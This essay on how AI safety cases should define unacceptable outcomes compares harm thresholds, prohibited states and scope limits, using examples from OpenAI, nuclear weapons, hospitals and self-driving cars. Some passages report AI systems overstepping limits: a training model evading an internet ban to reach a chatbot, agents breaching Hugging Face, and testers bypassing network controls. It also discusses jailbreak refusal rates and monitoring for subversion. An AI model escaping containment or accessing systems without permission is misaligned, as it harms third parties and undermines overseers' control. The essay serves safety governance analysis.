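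Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark in which models write attacks for known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then directed Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found more flaws and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold.

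This is good evidence that Astra is very capable at breaking into software. OpenAI still had to infer that a model which succeeds against one browser and one operating system could succeed against "many" critical systems. That inference seems reasonable, and if it is wrong, it errs on the side of caution. There is much less evidence for the next step, from the ability to severe harm. *Path to Astra* does not estimate how many people would misuse the model, how often they would succeed, how quickly defenders would repair the flaws or how much damage would result. The threat model establishes that catastrophe could follow, and the safety decision is based on that possibility.

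The same gap appears after OpenAI adds safeguards. The company reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for its predecessor. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't measure the probability of harm. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried eight times would have a 51% chance of getting past the refusals at least once (1 − 0.915⁸). OpenAI has other defences, including software that screens conversations and closer monitoring of risky accounts, so the true chance of a successful attack could be far lower, but nobody can calculate it from these figures. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

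OpenAI's two documents are further evidence that the capability thresholds do not come from the severity figures. The company's governance framework defines harm as 50 deaths or $1 billion, while its older policy uses thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Yet for both biology and cybersecurity, the upper two of the framework's three model tiers repeat the older policy's High and Critical descriptions almost word for word. If OpenAI had calculated separately how capable a model must be to threaten 50 lives and to threaten thousands, the answers would probably differ. It looks as though the company chose abilities that seemed alarming and then placed them under whichever severity figure the document required.

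A precise threshold can still be only loosely connected to harm. OpenAI treats AI self-improvement as Critical if, among other possibilities, a model produces a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. A company could measure the speed of research fairly well. But OpenAI's concern is that oversight can't keep up, and there is no figure for how fast research can go before that happens.

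OpenAI acknowledges some of these limits. It describes its automated tests as proxies, treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. It makes its final decision by "holistic judgment". This caution helps in deciding whether a model has a dangerous ability, but it does not provide the missing estimate of what people would do with that ability.

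### After a model crosses the threshold

Reaching a capability threshold is not itself an unacceptable outcome. OpenAI released Astra two days after declaring it Critical, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The unacceptable outcome is severe harm, or deployment without sufficient safeguards, depending on how strictly one reads OpenAI's policy. Astra would have failed a safety case that listed only "the model reaches Critical" as a failure, but OpenAI argues that the model is safe enough despite reaching Critical.

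The rule to halt development was also less absolute than its wording suggests. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical. The company says new safety requirements were in place by then. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether those requirements met the standard, because the 2025 framework had deferred specifying the Critical safeguards.

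OpenAI has since begun to replace the framework, as reported in Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company considered the original, written largely in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version yet, so the 2025 definition of severe harm is still the one to use. In the meantime, the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

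Later that month OpenAI proposed that leading developers adopt common capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. One measure under consideration is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. It would serve as a rough equivalent of an IQ score, combined with other tests, and all developers could measure it in a similar way. But a threshold based on general intelligence would be an even less direct measure of harm than one based on hacking or weapons, and OpenAI acknowledges that an intelligence score does not guarantee control.

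### Why set a minimum at all

OpenAI defends its high threshold by arguing that the worst risks should receive attention in proportion to their size. The company says it has other safeguards for lesser harms. A safety team has limited time, and it would spend most of that time on minor problems if every offensive answer and billing error required the same procedure as a possible pandemic. California's legislators had the related aim of monitoring the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies.

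A minimum level of harm is also fairly simple to apply after an accident, because investigators can count the dead and estimate the damage without knowing what probability anyone had assigned to the event. Capability thresholds are useful before an accident because they don't require a probability either. No AI-designed pathogen has caused a pandemic, so nobody has data on how often that happens, but a laboratory can test whether a model helps novices with the relevant steps. OpenAI likewise notes that new kinds of risk may need significant safeguards even though the harm has never occurred.

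California's definition is less simple to apply in advance, because developers must decide which risks are foreseeable and material, and what it would take for a model to contribute materially to 51 deaths. Two honest companies could reach opposite conclusions from the same tests. A severity threshold still narrows the disagreement, because developers who had to estimate the probability of every outcome would face the same uncertainty about many more of them.

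### Hazards below a billion dollars

Feakins and colleagues begin their criticism by asking whether goal misspecification counts as hazardous only once the damage reaches billions of dollars. The international standard they use suggests that it doesn't, since it sets no minimum amount of harm for either a hazard or a hazardous event. A severity threshold can define which consequences count as catastrophic, but a hazard exists even if its consequences fall below that threshold.

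The distinction matters in practice because the same fault can have very different results. A wrong dosage label might go on a drug that is harmless at twice the dose, or on one that kills. The hospital's software has the same defect in both cases, and the number of deaths depends on luck. An analyst who looks only for events with more than 50 deaths will ignore the harmless label, even though it could have revealed the defect without anyone being hurt. California's reporting rules partly address this by making a loss of control reportable if it injures even one person, but one that injures no one would usually go unreported.

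This criticism is decisive against a severity threshold that defines what is hazardous, but weaker against one that sets priorities, which is how OpenAI says it uses its own. But reviewers of a safety case see only the outcomes it lists, so if the developer handles smaller harms through a separate process, the case should say so and explain how warnings from that process reach the people who assess catastrophic risk.

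### When severity has no upper limit

The second criticism concerns the other end of the scale. Engineers usually calculate risk as likelihood multiplied by severity. Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. Any deployment with a nonzero chance of causing one then has infinite risk. A model with a 1 in 100 chance of ending humanity would have the same risk as one with a 1 in a billion chance, and a safeguard that halved the probability would appear to achieve nothing.

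One proposed remedy is to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until their cost is grossly disproportionate to their benefit. But if that test calculates benefit by multiplying probability by severity, a safeguard against an infinite harm has an infinite benefit. No cost is then disproportionate, and the developer can never stop adding safeguards. Relying on good practice instead of calculation would avoid this, but only if frontier AI had enough established good practice to rely on.

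A better first step is to give extinction a finite severity. With about eight billion people alive, a safeguard that lowered the yearly chance of human extinction by one in a billion would prevent eight statistical deaths a year. At HSE's old valuation of £1.65 million each, that would justify spending £13.2 million a year, or up to £132 million with the largest disproportion factor. This leaves out future generations, and nobody can measure a change of one in a billion, but an assessor can at least use the calculation to distinguish a good safeguard from a poor one.

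Severity thresholds avoid the multiplication, but they put everything above the minimum into one class, so an accident that kills 51 people and one that kills everybody are both "catastrophic". The limits for these accidents would be very different on the straight line that HSE's withdrawn guidance drew through its criterion for 50 deaths. The limit would be about 1 in 5,100 a year for accidents with 51 or more deaths and 1 in 800 billion for eight billion deaths, though HSE never meant the line to be used this way. A developer therefore needs at least a few levels above the minimum, with stronger evidence required at each.

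The hospital would set its severity threshold much lower than California's, perhaps at one death or permanent injury. It could also set a capability threshold, requiring a pharmacist to approve each edit before it takes effect if the agent can edit the dosage-label software. Unlike an AI developer, the hospital can collect data linking this ability to harm. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 label edits a year, one in 500 is wrong, and pharmacists miss one wrong edit in 100. Then 0.02 wrong edits a year would reach patients, or one every 50 years. If each seriously harmed five people, the hospital would expect 0.1 serious harms a year from label edits, which is its allowance for everything the agent does.

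## Prohibited states: outcomes that must never occur

Under a limit, the hospital tolerates wrong dosage labels as long as they are rare enough. It could instead use a prohibited-state definition, under which the agent fails the first time the pharmacy prints a label that the agent edited and no pharmacist approved. The agent would fail even if the label was correct and the patient never took the drug.

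The main advantage of prohibiting a state is that staff can detect violations early. If a hospital prohibits unapproved labels, an unapproved label appears in the pharmacy's records the same day, so staff can act on the first failure before it causes harm. By contrast, the hospital would need decades to learn whether serious harms really occur only once in ten years.

The hospital also doesn't have to decide how many deaths equal a billion dollars. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to Californian officials, the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A rule against entering another company's systems without permission would have covered the breach without anyone having to add up the damage. Three US agencies took a similar approach in voluntary guidance on incidents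 during AI training and testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the guidance concerns agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' rules or safeguards.

Finally, a prohibited state is hard for a company to get around. A company that fails to meet a numerical limit can revise its estimate, but it has no estimate to revise once the pharmacy has printed an unapproved label. The company can still dispute the rule's meaning or rewrite it, but outsiders are more likely to notice.

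### How "never" became one in a billion

For the US military, a nuclear explosion that nobody ordered is a clear example of a state that must never occur. Its safety standards require "positive measures", meaning design features, devices or procedures, to prevent a weapon in an accident from producing a nuclear yield. The standards contain no numerical threshold for this outcome.

Engineers need a definite requirement to design to, but for years military planners stated probability limits loosely. A limit of one in a million might apply to one weapon or to all weapons of its type combined, and to one year or to a weapon's whole service life. With about 30,000 weapons in the stockpile, these readings allowed very different levels of risk.

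In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, issued criteria that fixed the units:

- **Normal conditions.** Before anyone sends the arming signal, the chance that a weapon detonates through a component malfunction must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime.
- **Abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a crash.** The chance must not exceed one in a million per accident.
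- **One-point safety.** If the weapon's high explosive goes off at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

In a newsletter explaining one-point safety, Crawford (2023) writes that a detonation at one point puts unbalanced forces on the weapon's core and tears the assembly apart, so it "will never result in a nuclear yield". Walske's criterion, however, permits one exception in a million and does not count yields below four pounds.

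If each of 30,000 weapons has a one in a billion chance of detonating under normal conditions during its lifetime, the chance that at least one will do so is about 1 in 33,000. A 1957 military study had criticized such figures for counting random component failures but leaving out human error, which was a larger factor. Walske's figures also concern malfunctions, so the military needs separate rules for the people who handle the weapons.

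Designers meet the criteria largely by making the prohibited state hard to reach. Barriers inside a modern weapon keep stray electricity away from the detonators and open only for a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Other essential parts fail early in a fire, so the weapon becomes inoperable before the barriers fail. These passive features allow weapons laboratories to claim probabilities of one in a million or one in a billion with no nuclear tests and only limited testing of other kinds.

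More than twenty years after Walske's letter, an expert panel found that the military would have to modify or retire most of the stockpile to meet modern criteria. *Nuclear weapon safety*, which summarises the panel's findings, adds that for some weapons the data for a credible analysis did not exist. The United States had therefore kept weapons for decades without being able to show that they met its own definition of "never". No accident caused even a partial nuclear detonation, but bomber crashes at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and Thule in Greenland in 1968 scattered radioactive material. Both crashes would have counted as successes under a safety case that listed only nuclear yield, although the panel considered plutonium dispersal potentially serious, if much less dangerous than a nuclear explosion.

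The prohibition defines what counts as a failure, and designers use the probability to decide how much protection to build against it. If a weapon had exploded by accident in 1975, nobody would have defended the explosion as the one-in-a-billion case that the criteria allowed.

### Never events in English hospitals

The National Health Service in England introduced a list of "never events" in 2009. The list includes surgery on the wrong part of the body, objects left inside a patient after an operation and transfusions of incompatible blood. The 2018 version of the policy defines never events as serious incidents that are wholly preventable, because national guidance provides strong barriers that every hospital should already have in place. An incident counts even if the patient comes to no harm.

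Hospitals still report several hundred never events a year. In 2021 the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, which then investigated patient safety in England, concluded that several events on the list lacked strong barriers, so preventing them depended on busy staff following procedures correctly. A count of surgical swabs, for example, protects the patient only if somebody counts properly, whereas a window that opens only a few centimetres protects a confused patient even when no nurse is watching. The investigators recommended that the NHS remove events without strong barriers from the list. In 2024 NHS England consulted on options ranging from keeping the never events policy to abolishing it.

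Until 2018, the bodies that paid for NHS hospital care could withhold money from a hospital that reported a never event. The revised policy removed this sanction. A financial penalty gives a hospital a reason to argue that an incident doesn't fit the definition, and the NHS wanted staff to report such incidents and learn from them.

The list seems better at exposing problems than at ensuring that the events never happen. It makes hospitals investigate errors even when they do no harm, and a high count for one event suggests that its barriers are weak. But if a listed event happens every week, staff may stop taking the word "never" seriously. An organisation should list a state as prohibited only if it has a barrier that works without constant vigilance, and should set limits for other states.

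### Finding the states to prohibit

A hospital deploying a new AI agent has to work out which states are dangerous. One method for this is Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which defines a hazard more narrowly than "a potential source of harm". In the 2018 handbook by Leveson and John Thomas, a hazard is a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with worst-case conditions in the environment. Two aircraft flying too close together are in a hazardous state, even if they pass safely. A thunderstorm is not a hazard in this sense because nobody can control it, but flying into one could be.

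An STPA analysis has four steps, which the hospital could apply to the dosage labels as follows.

1. **Define the losses, hazards and constraints.** The loss is a poisoned patient. The hazard is that the label software holds an edit that no pharmacist has approved. The analyst turns this around into a constraint: the software must not use an edit before approval. A second constraint covers the case where the first one fails, and requires the hospital to detect the edit and stop printing.
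2. **Draw the control structure.** The analyst maps who can give instructions to what, and what information comes back. Here the agent proposes an edit, a pharmacist approves or rejects it, and the software prints the label.
3. **Look for unsafe control actions.** For each instruction, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to let it last too long or stop it too soon.
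4. **Explain how each could happen.** The causes might include a confusing screen, a missing alert or a pharmacist with 200 edits to approve before lunch.

The third step is the most useful for the hospital. A pharmacist might approve a wrong edit, or withhold approval from a correction to a label that is already wrong. The approval might arrive after the label has gone out. It might also last too long, if the agent changes the edit after the pharmacist approves it and the software still treats the approval as valid. Someone who wrote only "a pharmacist must approve every edit" could easily miss that last possibility.

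STPA does not assign probabilities. Leveson has long argued that failure rates make sense for parts that wear out but not for software, which does what its code specifies even when the specification is wrong. Her argument is weaker for an AI model, because testers can measure how often it makes a mistake on a given task. An analyst may also find dozens of ways to reach a hazardous state and, without probabilities, needs another way to decide which to fix first.

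### Bans in European law and the call for red lines

When Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply in February 2025, it banned eight practices, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Some of the bans are close to pure prohibited states. For example, a company may not build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras, and a regulator doesn't have to show that anyone suffered as a result.

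Other bans depend on harm. The Act forbids manipulative techniques only if they materially distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This is a severity threshold without a number. Some bans also have exceptions. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except for certain purposes, such as finding trafficking victims or preventing an imminent threat to life. Legislators did bargain over these bans, but before anyone had a particular breach to excuse, and the exceptions are public.

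None of the original eight bans concerns an AI system that escapes its developer's control or helps build a weapon, so a developer could obey all of them and still have no list of catastrophic outcomes for its safety case.

More than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, asked governments to write such a list when they launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They wanted an international agreement by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement, on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it. The organisers suggested candidates, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons or letting AI systems copy themselves without approval, but left the choice to governments.

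Governments do not appear to have reached such an agreement by late November 2026. The steps taken that autumn were narrower. The US guidance on AI incidents is voluntary, and the blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body for early 2027. The call's wording may have made it easy to sign but hard to carry out, because people can agree that red lines should exist without agreeing on any particular one.

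### OpenAI's rules for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The guidelines do not cover deployment inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

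Much of the detail concerns process. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone who did not write the safety case must look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report that includes an independent view of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run.

The guidelines also set conditions for stopping. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If somebody finds a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run. The Indian Express adds that developers should track whether models recognise when they are in a test, and set thresholds that would block further work. OpenAI had already adopted a similar rule for its monitoring in August. If the system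 flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary and staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if nobody has assessed the damage.

Most of these conditions are failures of OpenAI's own controls, and the harms those controls exist to prevent are left largely implicit. A reader can infer that a model in training must not attack other companies or hide its behaviour from monitors, but OpenAI does not appear to say which of these outcomes would by itself make a run unacceptable. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must ultimately be about outcomes, and that following a good process is not enough. By that standard, OpenAI's guidelines are better at describing how to produce and review a safety case than what it should claim.

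Thezvi noticed that the guidelines do not say an attempt at misbehaviour counts as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons, and he wanted them to. In a separate project that comes closer to this, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, is to spend four months examining four claims at OpenAI, alongside the company's safety cases. One of the claims, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". This claim names an outcome, includes failed attempts and specifies where it applies, and a single confirmed attempt would refute it.

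OpenAI's clearest prohibited state is live internet access during frontier training. The company had removed that access, but on 20 September a model got around the restriction and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused frontier training until 1 October and explained the policy publicly on 23 October, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). A question to a chatbot would not have come near any severity threshold, but it broke the internet rule, which was enough to stop frontier training for more than a week.

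### What a ban leaves out and what it forbids

Any company that keeps operating under a ban accepts some chance of breaking it, even if the ban doesn't mention probability. Thezvi quotes the security researcher Sean Heelan, who says OpenAI is determined to keep training while trying to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks the company should train only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. Thezvi replies that the right amount of expected damage is not zero. He would accept some interference if OpenAI could pay for the damage and did, but he considers damage with no clear upper bound a different matter.

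Thezvi's distinction is a good guide to when to use each kind of definition. A limit suits harms that are small, repairable and easy to compensate, while a prohibition suits a state from which the damage could be almost anything, such as a model loose on the internet. The company should still set a maximum probability for a prohibited state, as Walske did for accidental nuclear detonations, and publish its own estimate of how likely it is. Otherwise, readers who are told the state must never occur may not realize that the risk is higher than anyone would accept.

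A list can also miss what nobody thought of. Thezvi says he still worries about this "enumeration pattern" in the guidelines' treatment of remaining risks. Two techniques partly address the problem, though neither reveals a loss that nobody listed. In STPA, the analyst starts from the losses and can check that each one has at least one hazard attached to it. The analyst can also describe a state without specifying how it comes about. For example, Clymer and colleagues' claim that all weights will remain on the company's servers covers every method of theft, including those not yet invented.

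Wording a prohibited state more broadly catches more unexpected routes to harm, but it also forbids more harmless acts. A ban on live internet access, for example, prevents a model from reading an online encyclopedia. To let models practise browsing under such a ban, OpenAI built what Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes as an "offline world" of saved web pages. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, on the stricter measure of physically disconnecting data centres. He said this would require research teams at sites around the world and doubted that the extra security would be worth it.

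The ban's drawbacks also create pressure to relax it later. Engadget reports that OpenAI will keep the ban until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but that the company did not describe those safeguards. In November OpenAI still presented the ban as the responsible approach given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. It is reasonable for OpenAI to revise the ban when the technology changes, but it should write down the conditions for doing so now. If it sets them only when it wants to lift the ban, it can bargain over an absolute ban much as it could over a numerical limit.

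### A red line that someone can check

OpenAI has also expressed its internet rule as a broader principle, that it "must always be able to prevent" a frontier model from gaining "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet". The principle is sensible, but a reviewer would struggle to apply it. It concerns what OpenAI is able to prevent, which nobody can observe directly, and "arbitrary" could exclude a model that reaches only one website. A checkable version might read:

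> During a training run, nothing the model sends, directly or through another service, may reach an address outside the training cluster unless the address is on a list fixed before the run. A log that the model cannot alter must record every outside connection. Even one connection to an unlisted address is a breach, whatever the model sent.

The two wordings give different results in practice:

| Event | OpenAI's principle | Checkable version |
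|---|---|---|
| A model reaches one outside chatbot | Unclear, because the access is limited | Breach |
| Testers find a way out that no model in training has used | Unclear, because OpenAI might have stopped a model from using it | No breach, but evidence against the safety case |
| A model reads a saved copy of a web page | Allowed | Allowed |
| A logging service passes a model's text to an unlisted address | Unclear | Breach |

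The phrase "through another service" covers indirect internet access, which a rule about direct connections alone would miss. OpenAI found this problem in its own systems, where it had kept some connections for logging, metrics and authentication. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI's testing agents found flaws in almost all of these services that gave the agents limited forms of internet access.

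The checkable version still depends on the log, which will not record a connection that bypasses it. This version also does not cover what a model might do inside the cluster. Its advantage is that two reviewers with the same log should reach the same answer.

### What the hospital agent must never do

The hospital could add a second clause to its safety case:

> The agent has failed, whether or not it harms anyone, if any of these things happens once: (1) the pharmacy prints a label that includes an edit by the agent, and no pharmacist has approved that exact version; (2) the agent opens the record of a patient whom its current task does not name; or (3) the agent tries to change its own permissions or the log of its actions, even if a safeguard stops it. The hospital must then suspend the function concerned within 30 minutes unless staff can show that the alarm was false. Only the hospital's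 safety board may restore the function. The board must review this list every six months, and after any harm that the list did not cover.

The words "that exact version" close the gap that the STPA analysis found. The second item would forbid some harmless acts at first. For example, a task about a newborn may require the mother's record, so the booking software would have to name both patients. The third item includes failed attempts because no legitimate task should require even an attempt.

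The hospital should set a limit for missed urgent messages, such as those about chest pain, and reduce them as far as it reasonably can, rather than state that they must never occur. No simple barrier can prevent every miss, because recognising an urgent message takes judgement. If patients send 50,000 urgent messages a year and the agent misses one in 10,000, it will miss five a year.

Each clause covers some wrong labels. Software can block every unapproved edit from printing, so the hospital can make printing one a prohibited state. The hospital can't rule out a pharmacist approving a wrong edit, which would happen about once in 50 years at the rates assumed earlier. Such a mistake would not breach the new clause, but it would still count towards the limit on deaths and permanent injuries.

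## Scope-limited definitions: leaving the conditions that were analysed

Suppose the supplier of the hospital's agent replaces its AI model overnight. The next morning the agent books appointments as usual, the pharmacy prints only approved labels, and no patient comes to harm. The hospital has broken neither of its clauses. But the tests behind its risk estimate used the old model, so the hospital has no estimate for the new one.

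Under a scope-limited definition, this is already a failure, because the agent is now in an unanalysed condition, meaning one that the safety analysis did not cover. The new model may be safer than the old one, but nobody knows, and if the hospital waits for an injury to find out, it is in effect testing the model on its patients.

This definition also gives some protection against unforeseen dangers. For example, staff can see that the model's version number differs from the one in the safety case without guessing what the new version might do wrong. The definition fits Buhl and colleagues' rule that a system is unsafe by default, since nobody has argued that the system is safe in conditions that weren't analysed.

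### Unanalysed conditions in American nuclear plants

US nuclear regulators have used this idea for decades. They start from design-basis accidents, which a plant must withstand, such as a break in the largest pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor. Engineers use deliberately pessimistic assumptions to calculate what would happen in each accident. The plant's owner records the results in a final safety analysis report and keeps it up to date.

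In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed using frequency limits to help decide which accidents are likely enough to analyse in this way. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's expert advisers on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, describes the proposal. The design basis would include accidents whose initial cause, on a cautious estimate, occurs at least once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Engineers could use realistic assumptions for accidents with rarer causes, down to once in a million years, and could generally ignore anything rarer still.

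The advisers consider the approach workable but warn that some existing safeguards reflect experience with large water-cooled reactors and may not be enough for a reactor with a new kind of coolant. AI developers have even less experience to help them choose which failures to analyse.

A plant can also leave its analysed conditions by accident. An inspector might discover, for example, that a fire barrier is missing. The US regulation *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.72) requires the owner to tell the NRC within eight hours if the plant is "in an unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades plant safety", even if no radiation has escaped. The rule also covers a condition that has ended, if it occurred in the three years before it was discovered. While the event continues, the owner must also immediately report any "information related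 to plant behavior that is not understood".

The word "significantly" excludes many reports. Owners once had to report any condition outside the plant's design basis, but the current rule omits that duty, which NRC staff recommended dropping because some of the reports concerned events with little safety significance. The NRC's 2024 *Event Report Guidelines* explain that several pieces of safety equipment may be out of service at once for tests or repairs, and that a trivial fault can produce a combination nobody has analysed. Owners need to report it only if the pieces perform related functions or the combination significantly compromises safety. For example, an owner must report missing fire barriers that leave two redundant shutdown systems without enough separation, but not the loss of one system's fireproof wrapping when the other system is safely in a different fire area.

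When an owner can't readily tell whether a condition qualifies, the guidelines also let it finish evaluating the condition before the eight hours start. This reduces the number of reports that owners later retract, but a slow evaluation delays the warning. An AI operator that copied the rule should also set a deadline for the evaluation.

### One change to a plant and eight questions

Owners also have to consider the boundary before they change a plant. Under *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59) in the Code of Federal Regulations, an owner can change the plant described in its safety report without the NRC's approval only if the change doesn't require an amendment to the technical specifications in the plant's licence and the answer to each of eight questions is no.

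A hypothetical plant has two electrical circuits that power safety pumps, each with a diesel generator in case the grid fails. Each generator can supply 4,000 kilowatts, and the safety report assumes a load of 3,600 during an accident. The owner wants to connect a chiller, which needs 150 kilowatts. In the first design, the owner connects one chiller to one circuit, with a breaker to isolate the chiller if it develops a fault. In the second, each circuit has a chiller, and the same software controls both.

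| Would the change... | One chiller | Two chillers, shared software |
|---|---|---|
| make an analysed accident more frequent? | No | No |
| make an analysed malfunction of safety equipment more likely? | No, since 3,750 kilowatts is within the generator's capacity | No, if the software is reliable |
| make the consequences of an analysed accident worse? | No | No |
| make the consequences of an analysed malfunction worse? | No | No |
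| make a new type of accident possible? | No | No |
| make possible a malfunction with a new result? | No | Yes, because one fault could stall both generators |
| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier against radioactive release? | No | No |
| depart from the safety report's methods of analysis? | No | No |

For the first four questions, the owner may ignore a minimal increase. The designs differ on the sixth question. Large motors draw a surge of current when they start, so a generator has to start its loads in sequence. If the shared software started both chillers at the wrong moment, both generators might stall just after a pipe break. The safety report covers a pipe break with one generator out, but not with both out.

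The owner can install the single chiller if it keeps a written evaluation and summarises it in a report to the NRC, due at least every 24 months. The owner needs the NRC's approval before installing the second design, because nobody has analysed the result of the software fault. This applies even if the fault is extremely unlikely and the owner is sure that the design is safe.

This test is also more lenient than it used to be. Before the 1999 revision, an owner needed approval for any change that raised an "unreviewed safety question", which on a strict reading could include any increase in risk, however small (Federal Register, 1999). The revision allowed minimal increases without approval.

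The NRC's 2026 proposal would let owners answer the first two questions with a risk calculation. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a change could add less than 1 in 2 million to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, and the total yearly chance would have to stay below 1 in 10,000. The limit on the total matters because small changes add up. A plant that started at 1 in 20,000 could make about 100 changes, each just within the limit for a single change, before it reached the limit on the total. An AI agent updated weekly would go through that many changes in about two years.

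According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the calculation would supplement the existing analysis rather than replace it. Owners would still have to show that the plant kept adequate safety margins and several independent layers of protection, although the advisers found little guidance on how to judge this. In *Executive Order 14300* (2026), its slides for a public meeting in August, the NRC asked whether the new method would work for plants with digital systems and estimated that it would publish the final rule in December.

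### Vehicles that must know their own limits

Self-driving vehicles are a harder case because nobody can list every situation on a public road. Developers begin by choosing an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is meant to work. A robotaxi company might limit its cars to certain city streets, to speeds below a set maximum, and to weather without heavy snow.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, because the designers left out a requirement or the sensors have limits. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They try to shrink the worst group, "unknown hazardous", through analysis and road tests that turn unknown hazards into known ones they can fix, until the remaining risk is reasonable.

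A company can keep a system within its declared design domain and still meet a condition it has not analysed. In one accident, a robotaxi was following a long bus with a pivot in the middle. Its software tracked the front half of the bus but ignored the back half, and the robotaxi drove into the back half. A bus on a city street is presumably well inside any robotaxi's design domain, but the developer had evidently not analysed that kind of bus well enough.

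Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that "safe" has to include keeping a vehicle within the conditions its safety claim covers, which the usual definition of a safety case leaves out. An engineer can limit a safety claim for an aircraft to certain weather because a pilot is there to avoid other weather. A driverless vehicle has no one to do this, so a similarly limited claim is inadequate unless something else keeps the vehicle within those limits. By default, the vehicle itself has to do so. It should not start a trip outside the covered conditions, and it needs an acceptably safe response when something unforeseen forces it out of them at short notice.

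The evidence includes cars that still had a human driver. One group of collisions with emergency vehicles involved at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. The common theme was that the system did not enforce its design domain and did too little to keep drivers attentive. The eventual recall did not concern a single reproducible defect.

Stopping isn't always a safe response either. Several robotaxis stopped in the road after a concert elsewhere overloaded the mobile phone network. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. Nobody definitively showed that these incidents had injured anyone, but a vehicle that stops to avoid a crash can delay an ambulance. Developers therefore need to analyse how a system leaves its domain as carefully as how it works inside it. If the hospital's agent stopped when it received a message in an unfamiliar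 language, a patient with chest pain might wait all night for an answer.

### When an AI safety case expires

Clymer and colleagues' deployment window gives a safety case an expiry date, but an AI system can change a lot before then. Early company policies therefore tied new tests to effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. OpenAI's 2023 framework required new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after each sixfold increase, and Anthropic required a full assessment after a fourfold increase. Google DeepMind also planned to test after three months of fine-tuning progress, and Anthropic after six months of accumulated improvements.

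These triggers are easy to measure, but they concern only the model, not its surroundings. If the hospital connects its agent to the pharmacy's ordering system, the agent can do new kinds of damage without further training. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly addresses this by covering significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if earlier reports no longer reasonably apply as a result.

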